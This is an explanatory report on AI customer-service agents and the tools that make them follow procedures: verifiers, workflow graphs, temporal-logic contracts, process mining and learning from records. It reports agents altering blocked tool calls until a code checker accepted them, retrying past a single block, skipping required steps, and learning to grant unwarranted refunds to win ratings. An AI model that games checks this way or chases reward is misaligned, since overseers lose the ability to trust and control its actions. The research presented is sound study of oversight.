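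The main test used 50 airline tasks, and a task counted only if the agent got it right in all four attempts. ToolGuard, an earlier system, uses fixed code to check the details of a tool call and does not read the conversation. The last column shows PolicyGuide, a later design by the same team.

| Model | Agent alone | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
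| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 68% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate changes. PolicyGuard's gains came mostly from refusing forbidden requests more reliably. Asking GPT 5.4 to check its own actions against the same policy and checklist raised its score only to 50%, so a separate verifier seems to help. Newer models may gain less if they already skip fewer steps.

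The verifier can also be too literal. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", and the verifier blocked the change because the reply was not simply "yes". Gemini 2.5 Pro completed that task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but only once with it. The checklist, which another model had written, also contained mistakes, such as listing three free bags for some passengers who are allowed four under the policy.

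PolicyGuard checks only actions that change records, so it would not catch an agent that promises a customer a refund but never issues it. The company could still be liable for that promise, as Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer.

### A map of the whole procedure

A check at the moment of the refund comes too late if the agent has already done earlier steps in the wrong order. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore uses a language model to turn the policy into a workflow graph, in which arrows show which step can follow which. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier finds the first unfinished step and prompts the agent to do it. In the kettle case, the verifier would first prompt the agent to identify the customer, and would authorise the refund only after the customer had confirmed.

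This helped most in telecom support, where the share of tasks GPT 5.4 got right in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. With PolicyGuard, it reached only 20%. Over half of the telecom rules depend on the order of steps, such as having a customer change a phone setting and then testing the connection. The customer makes many of these changes, so PolicyGuard often has no agent action to check. In the retail tests, where only one of 28 rules depends on order, the score rose from 60% to 61%, which could be chance.

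On a smaller set of retail tasks, giving GPT 5.4 the map without a verifier cut its score from 57.5% to 35%, while the full system raised it to 72.5%.

Even with the full system, agents did not always follow every step. In 160 telecom runs, the agent reached the right result in 142 but met every applicable requirement on the steps and their order in only 90. For the agent alone, the figures were 79 and 28. PolicyGuide also blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent can make the change by immediately trying again. In stress tests, all 13 forced retries succeeded. Conversations took more than five times as long as with the agent alone, and the verifier cost about $0.40 per conversation.

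### Contracts on the order of actions

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide rely on a model's judgement, which can vary from one run to the next. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which uses formal rules instead. A contract sets requirements for the agent's tool calls, such as their order, number or amounts. It can also specify what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid approval data, so that a report can distinguish an agent's error from a fault elsewhere.

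Suppose the shop also requires approval before any refund. In the logic that ContrAgent uses, the rule is

(¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund.

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". The formula is therefore true if no refund happens until there has been an approval, or if no refund ever happens. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a program that is always in one of a few states. The automaton starts in "not approved", and an approval call moves it to "approved". If the agent tries to issue a refund before then, the software rejects the call.

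In the paper's example, a contract also caps refunds at $42. The software would reject the $50 kettle refund even after approval, whatever the agent argued. Depending on the contract, it could block the call, suggest a safe alternative or pass the case to a person. But it can only match patterns in the customer's words, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether an unusual reply means yes.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, the customer-service test whose rules are written in both prose and code. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025.

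| Set-up | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Suppose a company gets 1,000 requests, of which 950 are permitted. At these rates, the second model would block two more forbidden requests than the written procedure does, but the company would complete 380 fewer permitted ones. A company that measured only how many forbidden requests got through would not notice the drop in completed requests.

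Long procedures made over-blocking worse. With the procedure in its instructions, the agent completed 87% of permitted requests that involved one or two rules, but only 18% of those that involved ten or more. ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above throughout.

The comparison gives ContrAgent an advantage, because Xiao and colleagues built its contracts from the test's own structured rules. Few companies have a policy that precise, and turning vague prose into contracts can introduce mistakes. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work. The result is good evidence that software can enforce clear rules without much over-blocking, but it doesn't show how well contracts would handle an unclear policy.

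### Releasing one step at a time

Developers can also reveal the procedure to the agent one step at a time. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) used software that releases the next step only after the agent reports a result. They compared this with putting the whole procedure in the agent's instructions, in 15,475 trials with four models on tasks from SOP-Bench.

Agents that had the whole procedure in their instructions sometimes gave the right answer without following it. On tasks vetting business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs in which the agent had skipped the procedure. Releasing the steps one at a time cut this share to between 0% and 8%. Across 12 kinds of task, it also raised the share of runs that followed the procedure from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%.

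However, a run counted as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When the researchers required every expected tool, two of the larger models did slightly worse with single steps. The method clearly stops agents from skipping the procedure altogether, but the evidence that they complete all of it is weaker.

The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The smallest, Ministral 3 8B, gave correct answers backed by the procedure in 67.5% of trials, up from 61%. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points of overall accuracy. The biggest losses came on tasks where the right next step depended on earlier results. In video classification, for example, accuracy fell by about 22 points on average. An agent that can't look ahead has less chance to notice that it is on the wrong branch.

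Such software also cannot easily make up for a bad procedure. One customer-service procedure led agents to escalate cases before checking whether they were already resolved. In a pilot, agents that received this procedure step by step scored 14 points lower than agents that could read all of it. The record of each step made the fault easy to find, and reordering the checks reduced the gap to four points.

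The researchers excluded a warehouse task because its barcode-checking tool was faulty, and an agent that used it faithfully would get 41% of cases wrong. Agents with the whole procedure in their instructions had scored better on this task by working around the tools. Full enforcement would have stopped agents from working around the faulty tool, which is the main risk of forcing an agent to follow a procedure.

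### Nurses and barcode scanners

Hospitals have tried the same approach with people. A barcode medication system requires a nurse to scan the medicine and the patient's wristband, and warns the nurse if either does not match the order. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings, helped analyze how the process could fail, and examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

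A study of nurses scanning barcodes when giving medicines found 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Nurses put copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts and their own belts, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some carried medicines for several patients at once, scanned one package twice instead of scanning two, or muted alarms to avoid waking patients.

Many of the causes were faults in the equipment or the process. Wristbands got wet or chewed, batteries died, and carts did not fit into rooms. Sometimes the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the system accepted only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. A nurse who gave both tablets gave the right dose, but a nurse who scanned a copy of a patient's barcode on a door frame could give a drug to the wrong patient.

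The system let nurses override it if they recorded a reason, and they did so for 10.3% of the medicines and 4.2% of the patients they charted. An override at least shows that the check did not take place, whereas scanning a copied barcode can leave a record that looks like a proper check.

Koppel and colleagues worked out which errors each workaround could cause, but did not measure how often patients came to harm. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), a later Dutch study, found workarounds in 66% of medication administrations. The odds of an error were about three times as high when nurses used a workaround. This does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a missing wristband or a rushed shift could lead to both.

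Agents may also get past a check that is too narrow. When ToolGuard checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's calls, the share of completed changes that lacked a required lookup rose from 15% to 36%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the agent altered the details of blocked calls until the code accepted them, instead of doing the missing lookup. ToolGuard also let far fewer changes through, so the two percentages cover different sets of actions. With PolicyGuard, which tells the agent what is missing, the share without the lookup was 4%.

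### When enforcement is worth it

Enforcement is most useful when a skipped step could do serious harm, the correct order rarely changes, and software can check the step from reliable records. A cap on refunds meets these conditions. It is harder to check whether a customer has really agreed to a change, so a company could enforce the cap with fixed code and use a model to read the conversation and check for agreement. Enforcement also suits smaller models, which are more likely to lose their place in a long procedure.

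Suppose a shop handles 1,000 refunds. Without enforcement, the agent skips a necessary check in 40 of them, at an average loss of $10, or $400 in total. The procedure does not fit another 20 cases, and the agent handles 15 of those well by departing from it. Strict enforcement prevents the 40 skipped checks but makes the 15 cases go wrong. If each of those 15 cases costs $50, the shop loses $750 to save $400.

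The result changes if there is an exception path that lets the agent refer a case to a member of staff for $8. If the agent refers those 15 cases, plus ten ordinary ones by mistake, the shop spends $200 to save $400. The agent does not need authority to break the rule, but it does have to recognise when the procedure does not fit.

The hospitals' override records show how such a path can help and how it can fail. Battery failures led one hospital system to replace the batteries in all its machines. But in over three-quarters of the medicine overrides that the researchers could classify, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, not whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault. An agent's referral should therefore name the rule that blocked the agent and include the lookup result that makes the case unusual. If the same rule keeps appearing in referrals, somebody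 should check whether it is wrong, because the software will keep enforcing it even if it is.

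## Finding out how work is done from event logs

Hospitals could see from their override records how often nurses bypassed the barcode check. Most business software keeps similar records of ordinary work, because it stores each step and its time. Process mining is a family of methods that use such records to work out how people actually did the work. The computer scientist Wil van der Aalst has led much of the research since it began in the late 1990s, and over 40 commercial tools had reached the market by 2022, according to van der Aalst and Carmona's *Process Mining Handbook* (2022).

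An event log is a table in which each row records one event. It needs at least three columns: the case (such as one loan application), the activity (the step somebody took) and the time. Sorting the rows by case and then by time shows the path each case followed. Many logs also record the employee or the amount of money. The data are usually spread across many database tables, so somebody has to assemble the log and decide what counts as a case.

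Analysts use event logs in two main ways. In process discovery, software uses the log alone to build a model of work-as-done, as far as the system recorded it. In conformance checking, software compares the log with an existing model, such as the official procedure, to measure how far the recorded work departs from it.

### A worked example

Suppose an office's procedure for handling applications has four steps: register, check, approve and notify. Of 100 cases, 60 follow it, 25 skip the check, and 15 have the approval before the check. Discovery usually starts by counting how often one step comes directly after another.

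| Step | Next step | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Check | 60 |
| Register | Approve | 40 |
| Check | Approve | 60 |
| Check | Notify | 15 |
| Approve | Notify | 85 |
| Approve | Check | 15 |

Most commercial tools show a directly-follows graph, in which each box is a step and each arrow is labelled with the number of times one step directly followed another. A manager can see immediately, for example, that 40 applications went straight from registration to approval.

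The same graph can also mislead, because it shows how often one step directly follows another but not the complete path of each case. It has arrows in both directions between check and approve, which look like a loop, although nobody repeated a step in any case. A reader can also follow the arrows from register to check to notify and conclude that the office skipped approval in some cases, which never happened.

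A list of the complete paths, called variants, avoids this problem. *Re-Thinking Process Mining in the AI-Based Agents Era* (2024) gives the example of an invoice that a company pays twice, with other steps in between. The list of variants would show the double payment, but the graph would not. More advanced discovery methods produce models that can show that two steps may happen in either order without drawing a false loop.

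### Measuring the gap

The traditional way to check cases against a procedure is token replay. Software replays each case by moving a token through a model of the procedure. Each step takes the token from the place before it and puts a new one in the place after it. If a case takes a step when the place before it has no token, the software adds the missing token and counts it. At the end, it counts any tokens left over. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains that analysts read a missing token as a sign that somebody skipped a required step.

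The fitness of a case is

½ (1 − missing/consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining/produced).

The token at the start counts as produced, and the software consumes the one that reaches the end. In a case that skips the check, registration puts a token in front of "check". Approval needs a token in front of "approve", so the software adds the missing one. Notification then works normally. The three steps and the finish consume four tokens, and the start and the three steps produce four. One token was missing, and one remains in front of "check", so the fitness is ½ (1 − 1/4) + ½ (1 − 1/4) = 0.75.

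Alignments are a newer method. The software looks for the permitted path that most closely matches the case, then counts the steps that appear in only one of them. Skipping the check counts as one mismatch, because the check appears only in the procedure. Approving too early counts as two, one for the early approval and one for the approval missing from its proper place. To calculate fitness, the software divides the number of mismatches by the number there would be if no steps matched, then subtracts the result from 1. For the case without a check, fitness is 1 − 1/7, because the case has three steps and the procedure has four, which makes seven mismatches if none match.

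| Path | Cases | Token replay | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, check, approve, notify | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Register, approve, notify | 25 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Register, approve, check, notify | 15 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Whole log | 100 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The two methods differ on which departure is worse, and neither measures harm. If the office pays out on approval, in both kinds of case it pays somebody nobody has checked. Although 40% of cases departed from the procedure, the whole log still scores 0.92, which sounds reassuring. A manager should ask for the share of cases that fit perfectly as well as the average.

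Alignments replaced token replay for many uses because replay has several faults. When a case differs greatly from the procedure, the software adds so many missing tokens that later wrong steps can pass as permitted ones, which makes fitness too high (Berti and van der Aalst, 2020, *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*). Replay can also exaggerate how far a case differs from the procedure because, as *Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (2019) points out, it does not look for the smallest number of errors that would explain the case. Finally, replay does not produce a matching permitted path, which *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) gives as the reason researchers introduced alignments.

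An analyst can also give each mismatch a different weight, so that a skipped check counts for more than a skipped letter. Someone who knows the work has to choose those weights.

This method can be slow because the number of possibilities to search can grow exponentially with the size of the procedure or the length of the case. Berti and van der Aalst therefore developed a faster form of token replay that deals with the surplus tokens. Researchers still use both methods, and *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* (2026) reports them side by side.

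A vague procedure can also score high on fitness. One that allowed the four steps in any order, any number of times, would fit all 100 cases perfectly. Analysts therefore also calculate precision, which is the share of the behavior allowed by the procedure that appears in the log. Low fitness does not prove that staff are at fault, because the office may have stopped checking renewals years ago and never updated the procedure.

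### Dutch loan applications

Real logs are much messier. The Business Process Intelligence (BPI) Challenge is a contest in which anyone can analyse a log from a real organisation. TU Eindhoven's *13th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2017* (2017) describes a log of 1,202,267 events from the 31,509 loan applications that customers filed with a Dutch financial institution in 2016.

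The same institution had supplied a log of the same process in 2012. In that log, analysts could clearly see a workaround for making several offers on one application. By 2017 it had new software that supported multiple offers, so the former workaround was now an ordinary part of the system.

*Analysis of Loan Application Process Using Process Mining* (Carmona, Cofré and colleagues, 2017) reports 4,047 variants in the newer log, about one for every eight applications, built from only 26 activities. Many of them probably differ only in small ways, such as one more phone call, so the bank had fewer than 4,000 meaningfully different ways of granting a loan, but a manual still could not have listed every variant.

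The winning professional entry, *Process mining on the loan application process of a Dutch Financial Institute* (Blevi, Delporte and Robbrecht, 2017), came from three KPMG consultants. They began with the path the process owner expected, in which the bank assesses the application and makes an offer, the customer returns the signed offer with documents, and the bank checks them and pays. In practice, staff had to call customers about incomplete files in 48% of cases. The consultants took this as a sign that the bank had not explained clearly which documents it needed. The bank also rejected some applicants only after they had shown interest in an offer, although the consultants expected it to reject unsuitable ones at the start.

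The process owner suspected that customers who got more calls asking for documents were less likely to accept the bank's loan offer. Blevi and colleagues found that the bank made these calls after the customer had decided, so they could not have influenced the decision. Applications with such calls were more likely to end in a loan, but this does not mean that the calls helped. Staff only called people who had got as far as sending in documents, and those applicants were already more likely to get a loan than people who had dropped out.

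### What a log leaves out

Work done outside the system leaves no record. In the example office, a clerk who checks an application by phoning a colleague but never enters the check looks the same in the log as one who skipped it. Pinto Moreira, Haven and colleagues, in *Process mining with real world financial loan applications*, used the bank's 2012 log to study missing entries, such as when workers forget to register a task, and found that these gaps drastically reduced their model's precision.

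Some misconduct also doesn't appear in the event log. Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook describes a bank manager who opens a neighbour's loan application out of curiosity. The manager performs no step in the process, so the event log has no record of it. A separate file-access log would show only that an authorised person had read the application. An analyst has to combine the two logs to see that the manager had no business reason to look.

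The opposite error occurs when a log contains a step that nobody really performed, as with the nurses who scanned copied barcodes.

Time stamps can mislead too. If someone swaps the day and month when entering a date by hand, a check on 3 April appears to have happened on 4 March. Some of the 15 cases of early approval might come from a clerk who checks applications promptly but enters the checks at the end of the day.

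Such effects were large in the Dutch log. The task of calling customers after sending an offer took 13.98 days on average from start to finish, but only 1.00 day when Blevi and colleagues counted just the periods when the same user had the task. In one of their examples, the task lasted a month, but staff worked on it for less than two minutes. An employee opened it on 22 September and suspended it after 85 seconds. A colleague resumed it four days later for 21 seconds, and it then stayed suspended until the application was cancelled on 23 October.

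A log can show that a clerk skipped a step but usually not why. The 25 applications might have gone unchecked because clerks were careless, the computer failed, a supervisor told them to skip the check, or returning customers' details were already on file. Other columns in the log can narrow down the cause. If all 25 fall on one afternoon, a computer failure is likely. If all 25 are from returning customers, the clerks may have a sensible unwritten rule, but somebody has to ask them to find out.

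People also change their behaviour when they know that managers are reading the log, as Blau's employment interviewers did when managers counted their interviews. A clerk who hears that missing checks count against her can click "check" every time. Fitness would rise to 1 without any more checking, and the office would lose its evidence of the problem. Removing names from a log may not reassure staff, because the employer may still be able to identify them. The public version of the Dutch log was anonymous, but the company could still match every event to its own records.

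### Interviews and observation on a hospital ward

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) relies on watching people and talking to them. The analyst divides the work into functions, which are the things people do, and describes each by up to six aspects. Input is what starts the function, and output is what it produces. A precondition must hold before the function can begin, and a resource is something it uses. Time covers constraints such as a deadline, and control is whatever guides or limits the function, such as a protocol. The analyst then links each function's output to one of the other five aspects of another function.

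For example, the function "apply a restraint" might have a patient in danger as its input, a colleague's help as a resource, and the nurse having passed a practical test as a precondition. A directly-follows graph would show only what came before and after the restraint.

*Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done using FRAM on a hospital ward* (Tresfon, Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues, 2022) studied physical restraints on a 38-bed neurological and neurosurgical ward in Leiden, where confused patients sometimes put themselves or others at risk. The researchers drew one FRAM model from the hospital's protocol and another from ten days of observation. They then revised both in interviews with the ward's nursing expert, a hospital quality adviser and three nurses whose experience on the ward ranged from under a year to 20 years. They assured the nurses that they were not judging whether anyone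 followed the protocol.

The protocol set out a series of escalating steps and relied heavily on a doctor's judgement. The nurses began much earlier, by watching for restlessness, which often came before confusion and which the protocol did not mention. They looked for the cause of the restlessness and tried to distract or comfort the patient to avoid using a restraint. If that failed, they usually consulted an experienced colleague before looking for a doctor.

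The study also shows that the hospital's own records were poor. Nurses were supposed to evaluate each restraint on a separate digital form, but they found it unhelpful, seldom filled it in, and discussed patients at handover instead. The hospital used these forms as its main measure of restraint use. By that measure, the ward accounted for between 28% and 57% of the hospital's restraint cases, depending on the year. Tresfon and colleagues judged the measure misleading. Mining the forms would have repeated the measure's errors. It would also have missed the nurses' most useful work, which was avoiding restraints, because nurses don't fill in a form when they avoid one.

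The researchers and nurses turned what they learned into a three-page guide built around practical questions, such as "How do we deal with restlessness?" The ward used it to teach new colleagues. The researchers call the method very effective, but they did not measure whether restraints or injuries became less common afterwards. They also concede that the method takes a lot of time, and the results apply to one ward.

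The two approaches work well together. In the example office, an analyst could use the log to find recent cases without a check, then ask the clerks about those cases while they still remember them. That would take far less time than watching all 100, and the clerks would describe particular applications instead of their work in general.

### Mining the records of AI agents

Some recent research uses language models to help process analysts. *Evaluation of LLMs for Process Model Analysis and Optimization* (2025) tests whether ChatGPT can find errors in a process model and answer questions about it, so that people without training could check their own process models. Other research applies process mining to the records that AI agents leave. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), an early example, looks at how an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

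*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a log format for agents at the software company SAP. Each conversation with a customer is one case, and its events include the customer's message, each call to the language model, each tool call and each transfer to another agent. The log also records the cost of each step and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Because the format follows an existing standard, ordinary process-mining tools can read it.

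The method was tested on a simulated coffee shop with four agents, which took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. Eighteen practitioners generated 371 cases, some with deliberately induced failures. Conformance checking found that the order agent had failed to calculate a total, and that the barista agent had skipped estimating the preparation time and later remade an item. Among similar orders, the barista agent made the estimate in 13 cases and skipped it in four. Asked which information was most valuable, 78% of the practitioners chose these differences in how similar cases were handled, and 44% chose compliance.

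The experiment shows that the method can find skipped steps, but not how often agents in real use skip them, because the cases came from a workshop and all the agents used one model, GPT-4.1. The practitioners rated how useful the information seemed but didn't have to make real decisions with it.

Logs of an agent's work can be more complete than logs of human work, because every tool call passes through software that can record it. A person may make a check by phone and forget to enter it, but an agent's check goes unrecorded only if the tool it used isn't logged. Vu and colleagues note that without a record of the model's reasoning, an analyst can detect that an agent deviated but not why. Even recorded reasoning is closer to work-as-disclosed (what workers say they do) than to a direct view of the cause, since agents do not always admit to cheating.

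Agents' work can also change faster than an office's. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) points out that research on changing business processes assumes a largely fixed set of activities, whereas an agent's tools and roles may change during use. If developers replace separate tools for checking and approving with one that does both, a comparison with the old procedure will make it look as if the agent skips every check.

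Developers can use what they find in an agent's logs to improve it. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists diagnosing failures and spotting abnormal behaviour among the uses of these logs. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) combines several runs of an agent into a single graph of its workflow and also analyses each action's input and output text. A graph of steps alone would not show that an agent had performed every step but misread the results.

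*Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) builds new agents from records of human work. It mines the activities of each role in a software team, keeps those above a frequency threshold, and has a language model write a specification of the role. An AI coding tool then turns the specification into a working agent. The activities kept from the records determine which tasks the agent is responsible for.

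This gives an agent a description of actual work rather than the manual's version, but frequency is a poor guide to importance. At the Dutch bank, staff assessed possible fraud in fewer than 1% of applications for car and home-improvement loans. An agent built only from the common activities in those applications would never look for fraud. In the example office, skipping the check is common enough to pass most frequency thresholds, so somebody still has to decide which of the recovered paths an agent should copy.

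## Which departures from procedure an agent should learn

Suppose a lender's event log shows that staff approved a quarter of loans without the credit check that the procedure requires. Even though the habit is common, an agent should not copy it until the lender knows the reason for it. Staff may recognise applicants for whom the check adds nothing, or the credit agency's system may keep failing. The check may be a mock rule, or it may matter a great deal and staff may have been lucky so far.

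Rare practices can also be worth learning. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes agents that drew lessons from their own past runs. DeepSeek-V3.2's task-completion score rose by 2.9 points when it received a summary of twelve general rules, and by 9.5 points when it received all 191 lessons, even though 144 of them had come up only once. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 4.1 points from a twelve-rule summary, so the advantage of a long list may depend on the model.

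### Sorting the departures

*Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore* (Beerepoot and van de Weerd, 2018) examines twelve workarounds on a Dutch hospital ward, including why people used each one and how it affected time, cost, quality and flexibility. The ward's team lead then decided whether to prevent each workaround, redesign the process, adopt the workaround as the official method, or ignore it, and he never chose to adopt one.

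In one workaround, a second nurse who was supposed to check a medicine sometimes gave a colleague a personal code to sign off the dose instead. This saved time, but a wrong dose could go unnoticed. In another case, a trainee doctor logged in every morning as one of the physicians because his own account did not let him do work he was entitled to do. An agent that copied him would have learned to use other people's passwords, although the obvious remedy was a new type of account.

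*Working Around Health Information Systems* (Beerepoot, Ouali and colleagues, 2019), a later study of ten workarounds in a Dutch hospital, found that people generally rejected workarounds that involved a patient or work requiring a lot of knowledge. This is a sensible reason for caution, but the study measured which workarounds people in the hospital found acceptable, not which were safe.

The lender can sort its own departures in five steps. The first is to find out what the credit check is for. Suppose the check is meant to estimate whether the applicant can repay and to catch people borrowing under a stolen identity.

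Next, somebody should ask staff about particular recent loans, and assure them that the lender will not use honest answers against them.

The lender then needs to compare outcomes for similar applicants, because overall default rates can mislead. Suppose 1% of returning customers default whether or not staff check them, while new customers default 4% of the time after a check and 8% without one. If returning customers received 90% of the unchecked loans but only 30% of the checked ones, the overall default rate would be 1.7% for unchecked loans and 3.1% for checked ones. Skipping the check would look safer even though it doubles the default rate among new customers.

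A rare, severe loss may also not show up in ordinary outcomes. If one unchecked loan in 2,000 goes to an identity thief and costs the lender $40,000, the average loss is $20 per loan, which would justify a $5 check. Yet 1,000 unchecked loans have about a 61% chance of including no such theft. The lender therefore has to look beyond its own recent results, for example to fraud reports from other lenders.

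Finally, someone with authority over credit risk should approve any change, because a clerk can have a good reason for skipping a check that the law requires.

These steps can lead to different verdicts on the same log entry. If staff skipped the credit check only for returning customers whose identity they had confirmed and whose credit report was less than 30 days old, a new check would add little. The lender should then adopt the exception and give the agent its exact limits: "If the file contains a credit report less than 30 days old and a confirmed identity, use that report. Otherwise order a new one."

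Suppose instead that staff skipped the checks on afternoons when the agency's system was down and customers were waiting. They were coping with a missing resource, and the agent should not learn to skip checks in that situation. The lender should repair the connection or sign up a second agency. Until then, the agent should hold the application and tell the customer why.

If the skipped checks come mostly from staff who were just short of a monthly sales target, the lender should prevent the practice, even if none of those loans has gone bad yet. It can have software block approval without a report, and it should probably change the target too.

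### Learning from the best support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the best-known field study of AI trained on workers' records, and was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It covers 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave some of them an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore what it offered.

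The assistant's developers trained it on past conversations labelled with their results, and gave extra weight to conversations handled by top performers. This let it learn habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question before proposing a solution.

Staff received the assistant at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared each person's results before and after access, and adjusted for changes that also affected staff without it. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of staff, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. People with less than a month in the job improved most, and people with more than a year did not solve more problems per hour. With the assistant, someone two months into the job did as well as someone without it after more than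 six months.

If the assistant passes on the habits of the best workers, those workers should gain least from it. Two other results fit this explanation. Among staff with access to the assistant, the similarity between the messages of high-skilled and low-skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. During outages, staff still handled chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely, so they seem to have learned something. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence from the messages only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed. The estimates for the outages are imprecise.

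The assistant slightly reduced the share of problems solved by the most skilled staff and the satisfaction of their customers. These staff may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of thinking of better answers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found drawbacks for top performers, whose work the AI disrupted. In that experiment, AI improved the interaction with customers but not the resolution of their problems.

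Neither result shows how an agent would do alone. At the software company, staff adopted only 38% of the suggestions on average, and presumably filtered out many bad ones. Problems solved per hour is also a poor measure of whether anyone broke a rule. If a top performer had closed chats quickly by promising things the company did not allow, the assistant could have learned that habit too.

### Turning records into instructions

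More recent research tries to turn recorded work into written instructions. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the screens, clicks and typing of two expert auditors at SF Express, a Chinese logistics company, as they decided disputes over liability for damaged parcels. A language model then wrote a set of rules from these records. On 111 test cases, five models averaged 69.2% correct decisions with the rules and 70.3% without them.

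The researchers then corrected the rules in eight rounds, grouping the errors by cause and fixing each cause. The average rose to 78.9%, but they measured this on the same cases they had used to find the errors. On 139 new cases, Claude Opus 4.6 made the right decision 82.7% of the time with no rules, 74.1% with the first rules and 77.2% with the corrected ones. Zha and colleagues think strong models follow a written rule even when their own reasoning is better. The corrected rules did raise the share of cases in which Opus chose the right category for its decision, from 36.7% to 48%.

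The corrections also revealed undocumented conventions. For example, a reviewer who began a comment with "C:" was reassigning liability, which implied approval. Xerox's technicians passed on this kind of fact in stories.

SF Express used a version of the rules written as ordinary code. On 1,462 cases set aside for testing, this code was right 77.3% of the time, but approving every case would have scored 76.6%. The code correctly rejected some cases, so it was more useful than the small difference suggests.

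*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at BMO, a financial group, that checks documents submitted with mortgage applications. The bank's policies were written for human auditors. A language model divided them into separate instructions, which ESCROW then revised using reviewers' notes and the cases where people had overruled the agent.

| Instructions | Routine cases | Cases the policy does not cover | All cases |
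|---|---|---|---|
| Policies rewritten by a language model | 65.7% | 0% | 23.3% |
| The same, edited by experts | 71.4% | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| Revised by ESCROW | 85.7% | 62.9% | 80.0% |

The last column also includes cases chosen because agents tend to invent facts in them. The agent passed none of the cases outside the policy until its instructions included people's corrections. However, a case counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, and a bank needs the first attempt to be right.

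Corrections can also undo each other. In a test over four rounds of revision, the score on past cases stayed near 84% when the system rechecked problems it had already solved, but fell from 85.7% to 70% when it did not. ESCROW also rejects a revision that makes one type of case much worse, even if the overall score rises. At SF Express, a practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule version that skipped such tests, and accuracy fell to 66.8%.

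Other systems screen the records first. *SiriusHelper* (2026), which writes procedures from old support tickets, checks for tickets with unsolved problems or temporary workarounds for known bugs. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) has a model extract each step from a conversation, along with the condition under which it applies, and list anything ambiguous. The condition matters as much as the step because "skip the check" is dangerous advice without the 30-day limit.

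People still seem to be needed in this process. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a benchmark in which instructions selected by people raised agents' success by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. In *Encoding and automating implicit knowledge*, Kramper describes building an agent for a construction company. The agent matched an expert's final decision in 51 of 63 cases. Kramper personally approves every change to its instructions because models accept their own proposals too readily.

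### When an agent copies its own successes

An agent that learns from its own record can acquire bad habits without any human example. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that kept a memory of past cases and ratings. The agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then refunded a customer who had made an unreasonable request. It received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

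They also gave seven models invented histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. With these histories, the models took an action that harmed the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. Without them, they never did. Telling the models to treat the histories as references and decide independently cut the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, the results show that this harm can occur but don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

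An agent that saves a useful method from a successful run can also save an unsafe step within it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. Learning improved performance on ordinary tasks in 15 of them, but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A company that ranks methods by success alone will miss the unsafe steps.

### Where to put what the agent learns

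A company can add a lesson to the written procedure, give the agent examples of past cases, or train the model further.

| Method | Can people inspect the lesson? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
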